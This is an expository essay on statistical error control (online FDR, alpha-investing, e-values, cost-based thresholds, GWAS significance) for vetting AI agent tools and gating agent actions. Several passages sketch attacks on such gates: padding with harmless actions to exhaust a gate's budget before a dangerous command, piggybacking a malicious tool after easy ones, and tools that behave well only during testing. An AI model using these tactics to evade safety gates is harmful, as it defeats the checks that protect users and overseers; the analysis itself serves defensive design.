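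Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on seven months of half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers. Five known events, such as a marathon and a snowstorm, had disrupted traffic during that period. With a target FDR of 10%, e-LORD made 47 discoveries, e-SAFFRON 46 and e-LOND 33. For each method, 6% to 9% of discoveries fell outside the known events. In simulations with dependent data, SAFFRON greatly exceeded its FDR target. LORD++ stayed within its target, although no theorem guarantees this for such data.

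The extra power of e-LORD requires a stricter condition, which vetting can violate. Because e-LORD's limits depend on earlier results, each unsafe tool's e-value must average at most 1 *given* the earlier decisions. If an attacker submits ten tools that hide a payload with the same trick, and the scanner has missed the first, the e-values of the other nine will probably average more than 1. In that case e-LORD's guarantee no longer applies, though e-LOND's still does.

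### Tests that are still gathering data

With all these methods, the tester decides about each tool once, on the evidence available at that moment. A tester who runs sandbox trials on dozens of tools at once can also put off a decision and collect more data. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) presents SAVA, a method for streams in which new tests start while earlier ones are still collecting data.

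Yao, Sun and Gang describe SAVA for experiments that compare two versions of a product, A and B. At each point the investigator can choose A, choose B, continue the experiment or drop it. Neither version is the null hypothesis, and choosing either can earn wealth. SAVA can move that wealth immediately to other experiments still in progress, whereas earlier methods for overlapping tests generally fixed each test's allowance when it began. Yao, Sun and Gang report that SAVA has more power than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

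In vetting, A and B could stand for "admit" and "block", and "continue" would keep a tool in the sandbox when the evidence is too weak to call it safe or unsafe. But SAVA controls the share of all definite choices that are wrong, which combines both kinds of mistake. If a registry correctly admits 490 tools and wrongly blocks 10, only 2% of its choices are wrong, although every block is a false block. SAVA also counts a dropped experiment as a missed opportunity, not an error, but dropping a tool in effect refuses its publisher. An action gate can rarely choose "continue" unless it passes the action to a human.

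### When blocks earn the budget

If the null hypothesis is "this action is safe", a block is a rejection. Every safe action that the gate allows reduces its wealth, and only blocks increase it. During a long run of safe actions, the limits shrink until the gate can hardly block anything, which Ramdas and colleagues call alpha-death.

With α = 0.05 and the usual settings, LORD++ starts with a p-value limit of 0.00125. After 999 safe actions without a block, the limit falls to 0.0000009. A conformal p-value can be that low only with more than 1.1 million labelled safe cases. A coding agent could run 999 harmless reads and searches before its first dangerous command, and an attacker who controls the agent could ensure this.

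When hazards are rare, a gate has little alpha-wealth to spend, even without a quiet stretch. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) analyzes when alpha-wealth should be expected to grow or shrink. If 1% of actions are hazardous and the gate catches them all, it earns 0.05 once in a hundred actions, or 0.0005 per action, so its limits can't average much more than that. Limits that strict make the gate miss hazards, and each miss further reduces what it earns. If the example scanner from earlier sections spent its earnings evenly across actions, it would settle at catching about 7% of the hazardous ones.

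Rebjock and colleagues separate these two difficulties. Any method that controls the FDR, in a batch or online, has trouble telling rare anomalies from extreme but normal readings. Alpha-death is an additional problem of online testing. In their simulations, LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS lost nearly all their power as anomalies became rare. Rebjock and colleagues note that in practice anomalies typically make up less than 1% of a stream.

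### When admissions earn the budget

If the null hypothesis is "this tool is unsafe", the budget has the opposite problem. Most tools are safe, many are easy to clear, and each admission loosens the test for later tools. Ramdas and colleagues call the result "piggybacking", a string of bad decisions made possible by earlier good ones.

| Method, α = 0.05 | Limit for the first tool | Limit after 100 admissions in a row | Limit after 100 refusals in a row |
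|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget (alpha-spending) | 0.03 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Alpha-investing, a quarter of the wealth at risk | 0.012 | 0.56 | almost 0 |
| LORD++ | 0.00125 | 0.0097 | 0.00001 |

An attacker could upload 100 unit converters with p-values close to zero and then one malicious tool. Under this version of alpha-investing, the malicious tool would have a 56% chance of being admitted even if the scanner's p-value were valid. The mFDR guarantee would still hold, because an expected 0.56 unsafe tools among about 100 admitted is well under 5%.

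This resembles the dilution of a Benjamini-Hochberg list, except that here the easy tools have to arrive first, and anyone can use the budget they leave behind. An attacker who sees that a registry has just approved a large batch of simple tools could submit a malicious one without having to submit easy tools first. Someone could also sabotage competitors by submitting 100 obviously dangerous tools. The registry would block all 100, but it could then be almost impossible for competitors to get their tools approved for some time.

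LORD++ resists the first attack much better because its γs add up to 1, so its limit can never rise above α. SAFFRON lacks this protection. As long as no p-value exceeds λ, each admission raises its limit by the same amount, up to λ, which may be 0.5. The simplest remedy is to cap every limit at 0.05 or lower, which alpha-investing allows because the vetter can always choose to risk less. But once most tests reach the cap, the method is just testing each tool at a fixed level, regardless of the budget.

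### Forgetting old results

Ramdas and colleagues suggest giving less weight to old decisions. Their decaying-memory FDR multiplies the weight of each past rejection, true or false, by δ with every later test, where δ is slightly below 1. At δ = 0.99, an admission made 100 tests ago counts 37% as much as a new one. If the wealth has nearly run out, their procedure can stop making decisions for a while and resume once past rejections carry little weight.

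Rebjock and colleagues object that the procedure can't reject anything during the pause, however extreme the evidence, and that nobody has proved that the guarantee still holds after the restart. Instead, they add a small constant η to the denominator of the decaying FDR. Even if the procedure never rejects anything, a constant limit of αη(1 − δ) then meets the target indefinitely. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.99 and a generous η of 1, the limit never has to fall below 0.0005.

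A gate with that limit would falsely block about five of every 10,000 safe actions, which is a modest nuisance. However, it would no longer limit the ordinary FDR over the whole period. If those 10,000 actions included no hazards, all five blocks would be mistaken and the ordinary FDR would be close to 100%. Forgetting is also a weak defence against piggybacking, because an attacker can submit the malicious tool straight after the easy ones, before their effect has faded.

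### Separate budgets for separate risks

If payment tools had their own budget, admitting a hundred unit converters could not loosen the test for payment tools. Separate budgets weaken the mFDR guarantee only slightly, because expected numbers of errors add up across classes. With five classes, each with its own alpha-investing budget at level α, the expected number of unsafe admissions is at most α(E(*R*) + 5η) instead of α(E(*R*) + η). For 500 expected admissions at α = 0.05, this bound rises from 25.05 to 25.24.

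A small class, however, earns error budget slowly. If only two payment tools arrive each month and the registry refuses the first few, later ones may face a test that is nearly impossible to pass. The registry also has to assign the classes itself, based on the permissions each tool requests, because an attacker would describe a payment tool as something harmless, such as a unit converter.

Ramdas and colleagues offer a less drastic option, an online version of the weighted FDR. The weights may depend on earlier decisions, so the vetter does not need to know in advance which tools will arrive.

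### Withdrawing an admission

Online methods usually treat decisions as final, but a registry can remove a tool that it approved last month. Yao, Sun and Gang point to procedures by Fisher (2022) and by Fischer and colleagues (2024) that can turn an earlier non-rejection into a rejection when later results change the limit. These procedures let the registry withdraw a tool it had admitted if a rejection means blocking the tool, or admit a tool it had refused if a rejection means admitting it.

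So the existing methods allow approvals to be withdrawn under the null "safe", which protects harmless tools, but not under the null "unsafe", which protects users. Withdrawal also comes too late if a tool has already copied credentials or an action gate has already let an irreversible command run.

### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) applies the error budget directly to what the system lets through. Its example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and has promised that at most 5% of the answers it releases will fail a rule-based check. The promise has to hold for this hospital's answers at every moment, even as weekly training changes the model.

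The method tests 15 thresholds for the model's confidence. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that answers above it fail too often, and a running e-value measures the evidence against this null. The e-value rises when an answer passes the check and falls when one fails. The method certifies a threshold once its e-value reaches 150, which corresponds to 90% confidence after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 thresholds. It always uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases nothing if there is none. One variant resets the e-values at set times, so that a certificate earned by an older version of the model expires.

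Conformal Selective Acting never exceeded its error budget in 480 test streams, which covered eight question-answering benchmarks with six budgets each. In a live test on Spanish medical licensing questions, where the model continued to train between rounds, the model's overall failure rate was 28.5%. With budgets of 20% and 25%, Conformal Selective Acting and the three rival methods that rely on a fixed calibration set released no answers. The six other methods kept releasing answers, and each exceeded the budget at some point in at least 15 of 20 runs. With a budget of 30%, Conformal Selective Acting released 91% of answers, of which 27.2% failed.

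Khosravi and Huo conclude that when the base failure rate exceeds the budget, no method with a valid guarantee can act. Their own results show that this isn't always true. On a benchmark of US medical exam questions, the base failure rate was 31.5% and the budget was 20%, yet the method released 39% of answers, and only 11.4% of those failed. On the Spanish questions, with a different model that failed 26% of the time, it released 62% of answers within a 20% budget. A valid method can act if the confidence score can pick out a group of answers that is safe enough; otherwise, it has to refuse everything.

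The guarantee also allows a margin above the budget, which shrinks as more answers are released. In one run of a live mathematics test with a 40% budget, the failure rate among released answers reached 57.7% even after the first 500 releases. This did not count as a violation because it fell within the margin. When Khosravi and Huo deliberately put the questions in difficult orders, the method stayed within its limit in all 16 settings but released no answers in nine of them.

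A tool registry with 2% unsafe tools would start below a 5% budget, so the method would in time admit everything, as conformal selection does. With a budget of 0.1%, certifying any threshold would take at least 5,000 admissible tools with no unsafe ones, and five million or more with the cautious bets that Khosravi and Huo use. The method also requires checking whether each case, or at least each one in a random sample, was a failure. Checking only a tenth of cases can make certification take ten times as long. A hospital with an automatic check gets the answer within seconds, but a registry may not learn that a tool was malicious until months after admitting it.

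## The case for pricing each decision by its costs

A vetter using alpha-investing can refuse a tool that would have passed at a different place in the queue. Some statisticians think the vetter should base the decision on how likely that particular tool is to be unsafe and how bad each mistake would be, rather than on any error rate over a set of tests.

Rothman (1990) made an early version of the case in epidemiology in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. Corrections that prevent false findings also make researchers miss real ones. Rothman thought that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for everything. Frane correctly replies that Bonferroni's guarantee needs no such assumption, since it holds even if only some of the null hypotheses are true. But the correction still makes researchers miss real findings.

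Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, rejects both always correcting and never correcting. The right choice is extremely sensitive to the cost of each error, so nobody can justify a decision without stating those costs. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, also recommends cost-benefit analysis for decisions, in a form that allows for experimental uncertainty.

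### The break-even probability

Let *u* be the probability that a tool is unsafe, given all the evidence about it. *C*_block is the cost of a false block and *C*_miss the cost of a missed hazard. Then

expected cost of allowing = *u* × *C*_miss

expected cost of blocking = (1 − *u*) × *C*_block

Blocking is cheaper when

*u* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_miss)

This is a special case of the rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the classification with the lowest expected cost.

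If a missed hazard costs 99 times as much as a false block, the threshold for blocking a tool is a 1% chance that it is hazardous. An untested tool from a pool with a 2% base rate of hazards is over that threshold, so vetting blocks it. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the threshold is 10%, and vetting admits the same tool without testing it.

Evidence moves *u* up or down from the base rate. A 2% base rate means odds of 1 to 49 that a tool is unsafe, and the 1% threshold means odds of 1 to 99. To reach the threshold, an untested tool needs evidence that a safe tool would produce about twice as often as an unsafe one. If unsafe tools do harm in 0.1% of uses and safe ones never do, 703 clean trials are enough, compared with 2,995 for an ordinary test at 0.05 and 9,206 with Bonferroni. At a cost ratio of 9,999 to 1, the tool needs 5,316 clean trials. Neither the 703 nor the 5,316 depends on how many other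 tools the vetter is testing.

### The local false discovery rate

When the evidence is a scanner score, *u* has a name in statistics, the local false discovery rate. With "this tool is unsafe" as the null hypothesis,

local FDR at a score = share of tools that are unsafe × density of that score among unsafe tools / density of that score among all tools

In a large pool, a tool's local false discovery rate (local FDR) is roughly the share of unsafe tools among those with nearly the same score. The original definition required a Bayesian model in which each hypothesis is true or false at random. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, define a version without that requirement. They also prove that if false rejections cost λ times as much as missed rejections, then among rules that judge each item by its own score, rejecting when the local FDR is at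 most 1/(1 + λ) has the lowest expected cost. For tools, this is the threshold derived above.

The ordinary FDR is an average over the whole list, so it can hide bad decisions near the cut-off. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) reports simulations in which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the FDR at 5% while the last item on the list was false more than 30% of the time. An average at the break-even level is also a poor target. Suppose vetting admits 400 tools, four of them unsafe, and the cost ratio is 99 to 1, meaning that admitting one unsafe tool is as bad as blocking 99 safe ones. Admitting the 396 safe tools avoids 396 false blocks, but the four unsafe tools do as much harm as 396 false blocks, so the registry would have done equally well to admit nothing.

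In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) advise starting with a method and working out what costs would justify it. The table does this for the earlier example of 490 safe tools, 10 unsafe ones and a scanner that clears 80% of the safe tools at a limit of 0.05. It measures costs in false blocks.

| Rule | Largest p-value admitted | Cost ratio that would justify it | Total cost at 99 to 1 | Total cost at 9 to 1 |
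|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0001 | about 23,000 to 1 | 437 | 437 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.037 | about 190 to 1 | 155 | 121 |
| Each tool tested at 0.05 | 0.05 | about 130 to 1 | 148 | 103 |
| Cost rule for 99 to 1 | 0.063 | 99 to 1 | 145 | 88 |
| Cost rule for 9 to 1 | 0.29 | 9 to 1 | 298 | 39 |
| Admit everything | 1 | – | 990 | 90 |
| Block everything | 0 | – | 490 | 490 |

At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the familiar 0.05 threshold is nearly optimal, but only by luck. At 9 to 1, it does worse than no vetting. Bonferroni is little better than blocking everything at either ratio. Greenland and Hofman think Bonferroni makes sense only if true findings are very rare and false ones cost vastly more than missed ones. In this pool, true findings are safe tools, which make up 98% of the total, so only an extreme cost ratio could justify it.

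Evidence about other tools still matters when each decision is priced separately. If three of a publisher's four tools turn out to be malicious, the fourth is more likely to be malicious too. Greenland and Hofman criticise the blanket advice against adjustment for this reason, and recommend hierarchical models, which use the results for related items when estimating each one. The other tools' test results then change the probability that the tool is unsafe, but the costs still set the threshold.

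The rule also assumes that the costs of separate errors can be added together, which fails when one malicious tool can steal every password. Admitting a tool then adds an expected loss of *u* × *L* × P(no other admitted tool is unsafe), where *L* is the cost of the theft. If the other tools are almost certainly safe, the last factor is close to 1 and the rule hardly changes. If one of them is probably malicious, the formula perversely favours admitting more tools, because the passwords would probably be stolen anyway. The vetter should then choose the whole set of tools together.

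### Paying for a human reviewer

Doctors deciding whether to treat a patient can often order another test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test only in between, where it is worth its cost and risk.

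For vetting, the extra test can be a human review. Suppose a review costs a fifth as much as a false block and the reviewer is always right. At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, review has the lowest expected cost for any tool whose probability of being unsafe is between 0.2% and 80%. The untested tool with a 2% probability, which the two-way rule blocked, now goes to the reviewer. At 9 to 1, the range starts at 2.2%, so the registry still admits the tool without review.

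With the example scanner and a ratio of 99 to 1, about 192 of the 500 tools would go to review, and the total loss would fall from the equivalent of 145 false blocks to about 53. Much of that gain depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 10% of unsafe tools and refuses 5% of safe ones, the range of risk in which review is worthwhile shrinks to between 0.3% and 7%. Tools above that range are too risky to leave to someone who misses one hazard in ten. If a user approves 93% of requests without reading them, asking is never worthwhile.

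Admission can also have more than two levels. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) describes a study of dog diets in which the sponsor takes a bigger step as the evidence gets stronger. At an alpha level of 0.05, the sponsor encourages local vets to promote low-fat food. At 0.01, it recommends such diets on its website, and at 0.001, it starts making the food. A registry could similarly let a new tool read public web pages on modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence before letting it send email or move money.

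### Returns from experiments at Netflix

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to Netflix's product tests. Each test compares a proposed change with the current product on a metric such as long-term retention. The usual practice is to launch the change if the p-value is below 0.05. Sudijono and colleagues instead asked which changes to launch to maximize total improvement.

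To maximise expected returns, a company would launch a change whenever its expected benefit is positive, given both the test result and the record of similar past tests. This rule provably always amounts to some p-value threshold, so a company can adopt it by changing one number in its existing software. If past effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the threshold is exactly 0.5. For one Netflix programme, with five million users in each test, it was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulation with similar figures, keeping the 0.05 threshold could forfeit nearly 80% of the possible returns.

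These results leave out the cost of building and maintaining a change. A threshold of 0.05 becomes optimal if implementation costs about nine times the size of the average past effect, which at Netflix is roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. It also becomes optimal if the company weighs losses about 60 times as heavily as gains, a degree of caution that Sudijono and colleagues consider unusual for a product change.

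The best threshold at Netflix is lenient because a bad change loses about as much as a good one gains, and most changes do little either way. A tool registry gains a little from each safe tool and loses a lot from each unsafe one, such as a tool that steals passwords. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 99, admitting an untested tool from a pool in which 2% are unsafe loses 1 on average. If the loss were also 1, admitting it would gain 0.96. The same calculation that favours more launches at Netflix therefore favours requiring evidence before a registry admits a tool.

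Sudijono and colleagues acknowledge Lindon's concern about building on false findings. They suggest that a company could launch a change on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before building further ideas on it. They also note that there is little research on how much false findings harm later innovation.

### Guessed costs and guessed base rates

Sudijono and colleagues concede that costs are hard to measure even at Netflix, where each change adds complexity that does not appear in any budget. Gao, studying monitors that read a model's activations, gives a formula for the benefit of alarms minus their cost but then uses a false-alarm budget instead. The experiments did not measure the cost of a false alarm.

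A rough guess at the cost ratio may be good enough. In the example, a vetter who assumes a ratio of 199 to 1 when the true ratio is 99 to 1 incurs costs about 8% higher than necessary, while one who assumes 9 to 1 incurs twice the necessary costs. The base rate enters the rule in the same way, through its odds, so doubling a small base rate has nearly the same effect as doubling the cost ratio.

Choosing the reference class, the group of tools used to calculate the base rate, is harder. Suppose two of 20 payment tools are unsafe and all 480 unit converters are safe. The base rate of unsafe tools is 0.4% among all 500, so a registry that blocks any tool with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe would admit an untested payment tool. The base rate among payment tools alone is 10%, so the registry would block the tool if it used that rate. Xiang and colleagues recommend a narrower reference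 class when the analyst knows something relevant about an item, but a narrower class has fewer cases from which to estimate the rate.

Soloff and colleagues offer a method that needs no base rate. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and subtracts ℓ × *k*/*m* from the *k*-th. It then rejects every null hypothesis up to the point where the difference is lowest, or none if the difference is never below zero. If the p-values are independent, the last rejection is false with probability at most ℓ. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, ℓ is 0.05. Among the ten tools from the Benjamini-Hochberg example, the difference is −0.004 for the calendar, the lowest of the ten, and −0.003 for the weather tool, so the method admits only the calendar. Benjamini-Hochberg at the same 5% admitted five. Because the method doesn't use the base rate, it has to allow for a pool in which every tool is unsafe.

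The two errors also harm different people. A false block hurts the publisher and anyone who wanted the tool, while a missed hazard hurts users and perhaps strangers whose data those users hold. Greenland considers strong disagreement among such groups inevitable. A common error rate does not avoid the dispute, because each rate in the table implies its own relative weighting of the two errors.

### When one rare disaster dominates the sum

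Suppose 90% of missed hazards are each as bad as 10 false blocks, and nearly all the rest are as bad as 100. The average missed hazard is then as bad as about 19 false blocks and the break-even threshold is 5%, so a registry with a 2% base rate of hazards admits untested tools. If one missed hazard in a thousand is a disaster as bad as a million false blocks, the average rises to about 1,019 and the threshold drops to 0.1%. If the disaster is ten times rarer, the threshold is about 0.8%.

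The decision now depends almost entirely on how often malicious tools cause disasters, which nobody has observed. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand at the usual 5% level, the registry would need to have studied about 3,000 malicious tools without finding a disaster. Someone who thinks that no amount of convenience could make up for such a loss cannot use the rule, because it needs a finite cost for the loss. This is probably the best argument for a fixed cap on the chance of a disaster, though choosing the cap takes much the same judgement as choosing the cost.

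### Applicants who respond to the threshold

The rule takes the base rate as given, but the people who submit tools can see how strict the vetting is. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a false approval. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to make $40 million by running the trial. If approval were worth only $100 million, the company would expect to lose $5 million and would not run the trial.

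A bad applicant profits when the false-approval rate exceeds the cost of applying divided by the reward. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this rule to companies that seek approval for AI models. Above that rate, every provider with a non-compliant model seeks approval. Uploading a tool costs very little. If an attacker spends $10 to upload one and a successful theft brings in $10,000, vetting deters the attacker only if it approves fewer than one malicious tool in a thousand.

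Accounting for deterrence can reverse the comparison in the table. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the limit of 0.29 gave a total cost of 39, compared with 103 for a limit of 0.05. If the looser limit attracts another 90 malicious tools, its cost rises to 272. A registry that then updated its base rate would tighten the limit, which would drive the attackers away. The base rate would then fall, which would justify loosening the limit again.

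Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, avoid this cycle by having the regulator choose one threshold in advance, taking into account how applicants will react. The regulator still minimises a weighted sum of both kinds of mistake. Applicants know how good their product is, and decide whether to apply and how large a trial to run. A looser threshold draws in weaker products. Applicants whose product is worse than existing ones always choose the smallest trial allowed, because more data would make a lucky pass less likely. This is a reason for a registry to set a minimum number of sandbox trials.

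Strictness can also cause hidden mistakes in this model, because a good product counts as a mistake if its maker never applies. Makers of low-revenue drugs are the most likely not to apply, and a volunteer who maintains a free tool might not apply either. Hossain and colleagues compared their model with data on three categories of drugs and found that 0.05 fits the median revenues in those markets well.

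A different remedy is to make the reward depend on the evidence. Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, showed that the schemes under which a bad applicant cannot expect a profit are those whose reward is at most the entry cost times an e-value. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to evidence that builds up over time, with applicants who can stop whenever it suits them. In one of their schemes, the applicant earns a reward each time the running e-value first reaches a milestone. A bad applicant reaches a milestone of *a* with probability at most 1/*a*, so the scheme deters bad applicants if

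sum of (reward / milestone) ≤ entry cost

A registry that charges publishers a nonrefundable $100 deposit could grant access worth $1,000 at an e-value of 20 and access worth a further $50,000 at an e-value of 1,000. A thief could expect to gain at most $50 from each grant, so the total would not exceed the deposit. The registry would have to know what access is worth to a thief, and the e-values would have to be valid even for tools written to behave well during testing.

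Cost-based vetting can therefore cope with strategic applicants, but it loses part of its original appeal because the registry can no longer treat each tool as a separate decision. The registry has to estimate the costs of a published policy, taking into account how that policy affects who applies.

### Four questions of fact

Supporters of the four criteria could agree on all the mathematics and still choose differently, because they expect different answers to these questions:

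- **What does strictness lose?** Family-wise control is easier to defend if the tools it blocks have good substitutes, or if the evidence is strong enough for most safe tools to pass anyway.
- **What does leniency let through?** FDR control and running error budgets accept some false admissions, which is reasonable if most are minor and someone catches the rest later.
- **How rare are hazards?** At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, a registry should block untested tools if 2% are unsafe and admit them if 0.2% are.
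- **What does each mistake cost in use?** A false block may cost an agent one retry or the whole task, and a missed hazard may cost a lost file or every password a company has.

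## What strict thresholds cost and prevent: evidence from genomics

What a strict threshold misses and what it keeps out are largely empirical questions, and genetics has unusually good data on both. Geneticists have used one of the strictest thresholds in science for well over a decade, and later, larger studies have shown which of the excluded findings were real.

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, compares people's DNA at hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, the places where people commonly differ. For each variant, the null hypothesis is that it is not associated with the disease or trait under study. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers count findings by locus, a small region of DNA.

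Earlier studies tested a few "candidate" genes, usually at ordinary thresholds such as 0.05. Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002), in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, examined 166 reported associations that had each been studied at least three times and found that only six had replicated consistently. Well over half of the rest had been found again at least once, so they were not all flukes. *Genetics in psychiatry* describes a later analysis that pooled the follow-up studies for 25 associations and found support for eight, with very modest effects. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* quotes a review in which leading geneticists blame low power, lenient thresholds and neglected sources of bias.

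### How geneticists arrived at 5 × 10⁻⁸

Correcting only for the tests a study runs would not have solved the problem. Suppose someone tests one randomly chosen variant and gets a p-value of 0.05. A single test needs no correction, but in *Estimation of Significance Thresholds for Genomewide Association Scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) call it absurd to believe the result, because there was almost no reason to expect an association at that variant. They argue that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, however little of it a study covers.

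Risch and Merikangas had proposed such a threshold in 1996. They assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each, and a separate test for each variant's two versions. That makes a million tests, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but the threshold stayed in use because other methods gave similar answers. In 2005 the International HapMap Consortium, which mapped common human variation, estimated that testing each stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to running 150 independent tests. Across three billion letters that makes 900,000 tests and a limit of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

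Dudbridge and Gusnanto took DNA data from about 3,000 people in Britain, split them at random into fake "patients" and "controls" 10,000 times, and recorded the smallest p-value that chance produced each time. They then extrapolated to the whole genome and got a significance threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

Geneticists agree less on the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold than they appear to. Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008), in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, counted each block of correlated variants as one test. This gave about 164,000 tests for people of European descent, with a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and 289,000 tests for the Yoruba of West Africa. *Genome-wide association study identifying novel risk variants associated with glycaemic traits*, a 2025 study of people in Africa, kept 5 × 10⁻⁸ but notes that there is still no consensus on a revised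 threshold, or on whether it should be the same for every population.

### The same kind of number from base rates

In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British collaboration studying seven common diseases, used a different argument. It began with a guess that about ten of a million independent regions of the genome would affect a given disease, so the odds that any one region did were about 1 to 100,000. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, set out the rest of the calculation:

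odds that a finding is true = prior odds × power / α

The consortium assumed a power of 0.5 and wanted odds of 10 to 1:

10 = (1/100,000) × 0.5/α

α = 0.5/(100,000 × 10) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This formula does not include the number of tests, which affects the result only through the guess about how rare true associations are. At α = 0.05, the formula gives one true finding for every 10,000 false ones.

The resulting threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁷, is ten times looser than the Bonferroni limit for a million tests. In a million independent tests it allows an average of 0.5 false findings, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. If power stayed at 0.5, the stricter 5 × 10⁻⁸ would give odds of 100 to 1 that a finding is true. Those odds assume a disease with ten relevant regions. For a trait with a thousand, the same threshold gives odds of 10,000 to 1. A family-wise threshold therefore also sets a standard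 of proof that varies with the base rate, whether or not anyone chose it.

The consortium reported 21 associations from tests of single variants. By the time Dudbridge and Gusnanto wrote, researchers had tried to replicate 11 of the consortium's findings and succeeded with ten. If the eleventh was false, the study had failed by the family-wise criterion, and its false discovery proportion was 9%. It met only its own target of 10 to 1, yet geneticists widely considered it a success. Dudbridge and Gusnanto conclude that family-wise control is too conservative for judging individual associations. They also warn that luck may have played a part, since only three of the 21 p-values fell between the two thresholds, 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

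### Old studies checked against larger ones

Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, measured what the stricter threshold misses. They applied several error criteria to older studies of five traits and checked the results against the largest later study of each trait. For three blood lipids (HDL cholesterol, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides), the older study had 19,840 participants and the later one 188,577. The height studies had 133,653 and about 694,000 participants, and the body mass index (BMI) studies had 123,865 and 681,275. They counted a locus as true if its strongest variant was closely correlated with one that passed the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold in the later study.

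Because the later studies only approximate the truth, Chen and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations per trait, using real people's DNA and traits with known genetic causes. For the FDR methods, they tested only the strongest variant at each locus, because one real locus with hundreds of correlated variants could otherwise dilute the share of false findings, as easy tools can. The Bayesian method estimates each locus's probability of being false and accepts loci as long as the average probability among those accepted stays within 5%.

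Each cell below gives the number of true loci, then the number of false ones. The lipid columns are totals across all three lipids, and the simulated figures are averages.

| Rule | Lipids, real | Height, real | BMI, real | Lipids, simulated | Height, simulated | BMI, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 38 / 2 | 157 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 32 / 0.6 | 181 / 1.6 | 39 / 0.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44 / 6 | 217 / 1 | 37 / 0 | 38 / 2.1 | 223 / 4.9 | 58 / 2.7 |
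| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55 / 24 | 312 / 2 | 55 / 1 | 52 / 12.6 | 283 / 16 | 90 / 11 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 43 / 6 | 351 / 2 | 41 / 1 | 38 / 1.7 | 301 / 22 | 77 / 6.6 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 5% | 36 / 0 | 197 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 29 / 0.4 | 217 / 4.3 | 41 / 0.8 |
| Bayesian FDR, 5% | 44 / 4 | 338 / 2 | 35 / 0 | 34 / 1.1 | 317 / 28 | 67 / 3.9 |

For height, the strict threshold missed many true loci. In the simulations, Benjamini-Hochberg found 120 more true loci than 5 × 10⁻⁸ did, along with about 20 more false ones. In the real data, it more than doubled the number of true loci and added two false ones. The base rate explains much of this. The later height study found 1,100 loci, about a hundred times as many as the Wellcome Trust consortium had assumed for a disease.

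The lipid studies were much smaller, and loosening the threshold brought less benefit. In the real data, going from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ added 11 true loci and 18 false ones. False loci then made up 30% of the whole list but 62% of the additions. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to loosen a threshold.

Smaller samples give a study less power, so fewer of the loci it gains from a looser threshold are true. In simulations of BMI, 41% of the loci gained by moving from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ were true with 8,816 people, 72% with 19,840 and 90% with 123,865. A low-powered study therefore needs a stricter threshold than a high-powered one to be equally reliable. A weak scanner likewise needs a stricter limit than a strong one, although an operator whose scanner clears few tools will be tempted to loosen it.

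The FDR methods did not always hit their targets. In the simulations, Benjamini-Hochberg's false share was 6.8% for height and 7.9% for BMI, against a target of 5%. Both figures fell to just over 5% when Chen and colleagues used a looser definition of a true locus. Benjamini-Hochberg controlled the false share poorly at targets of 1% and 3%. Benjamini-Yekutieli was stricter than its target required, with a false share of at most 3.4% even at a target of 15%.

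The real-data figures may make the looser rules look better than they are, because everyone in the older studies was also in the later ones. A chance association in the older data was therefore more likely to pass the later test. The simulations avoid this problem, and they show more false loci for height and BMI.

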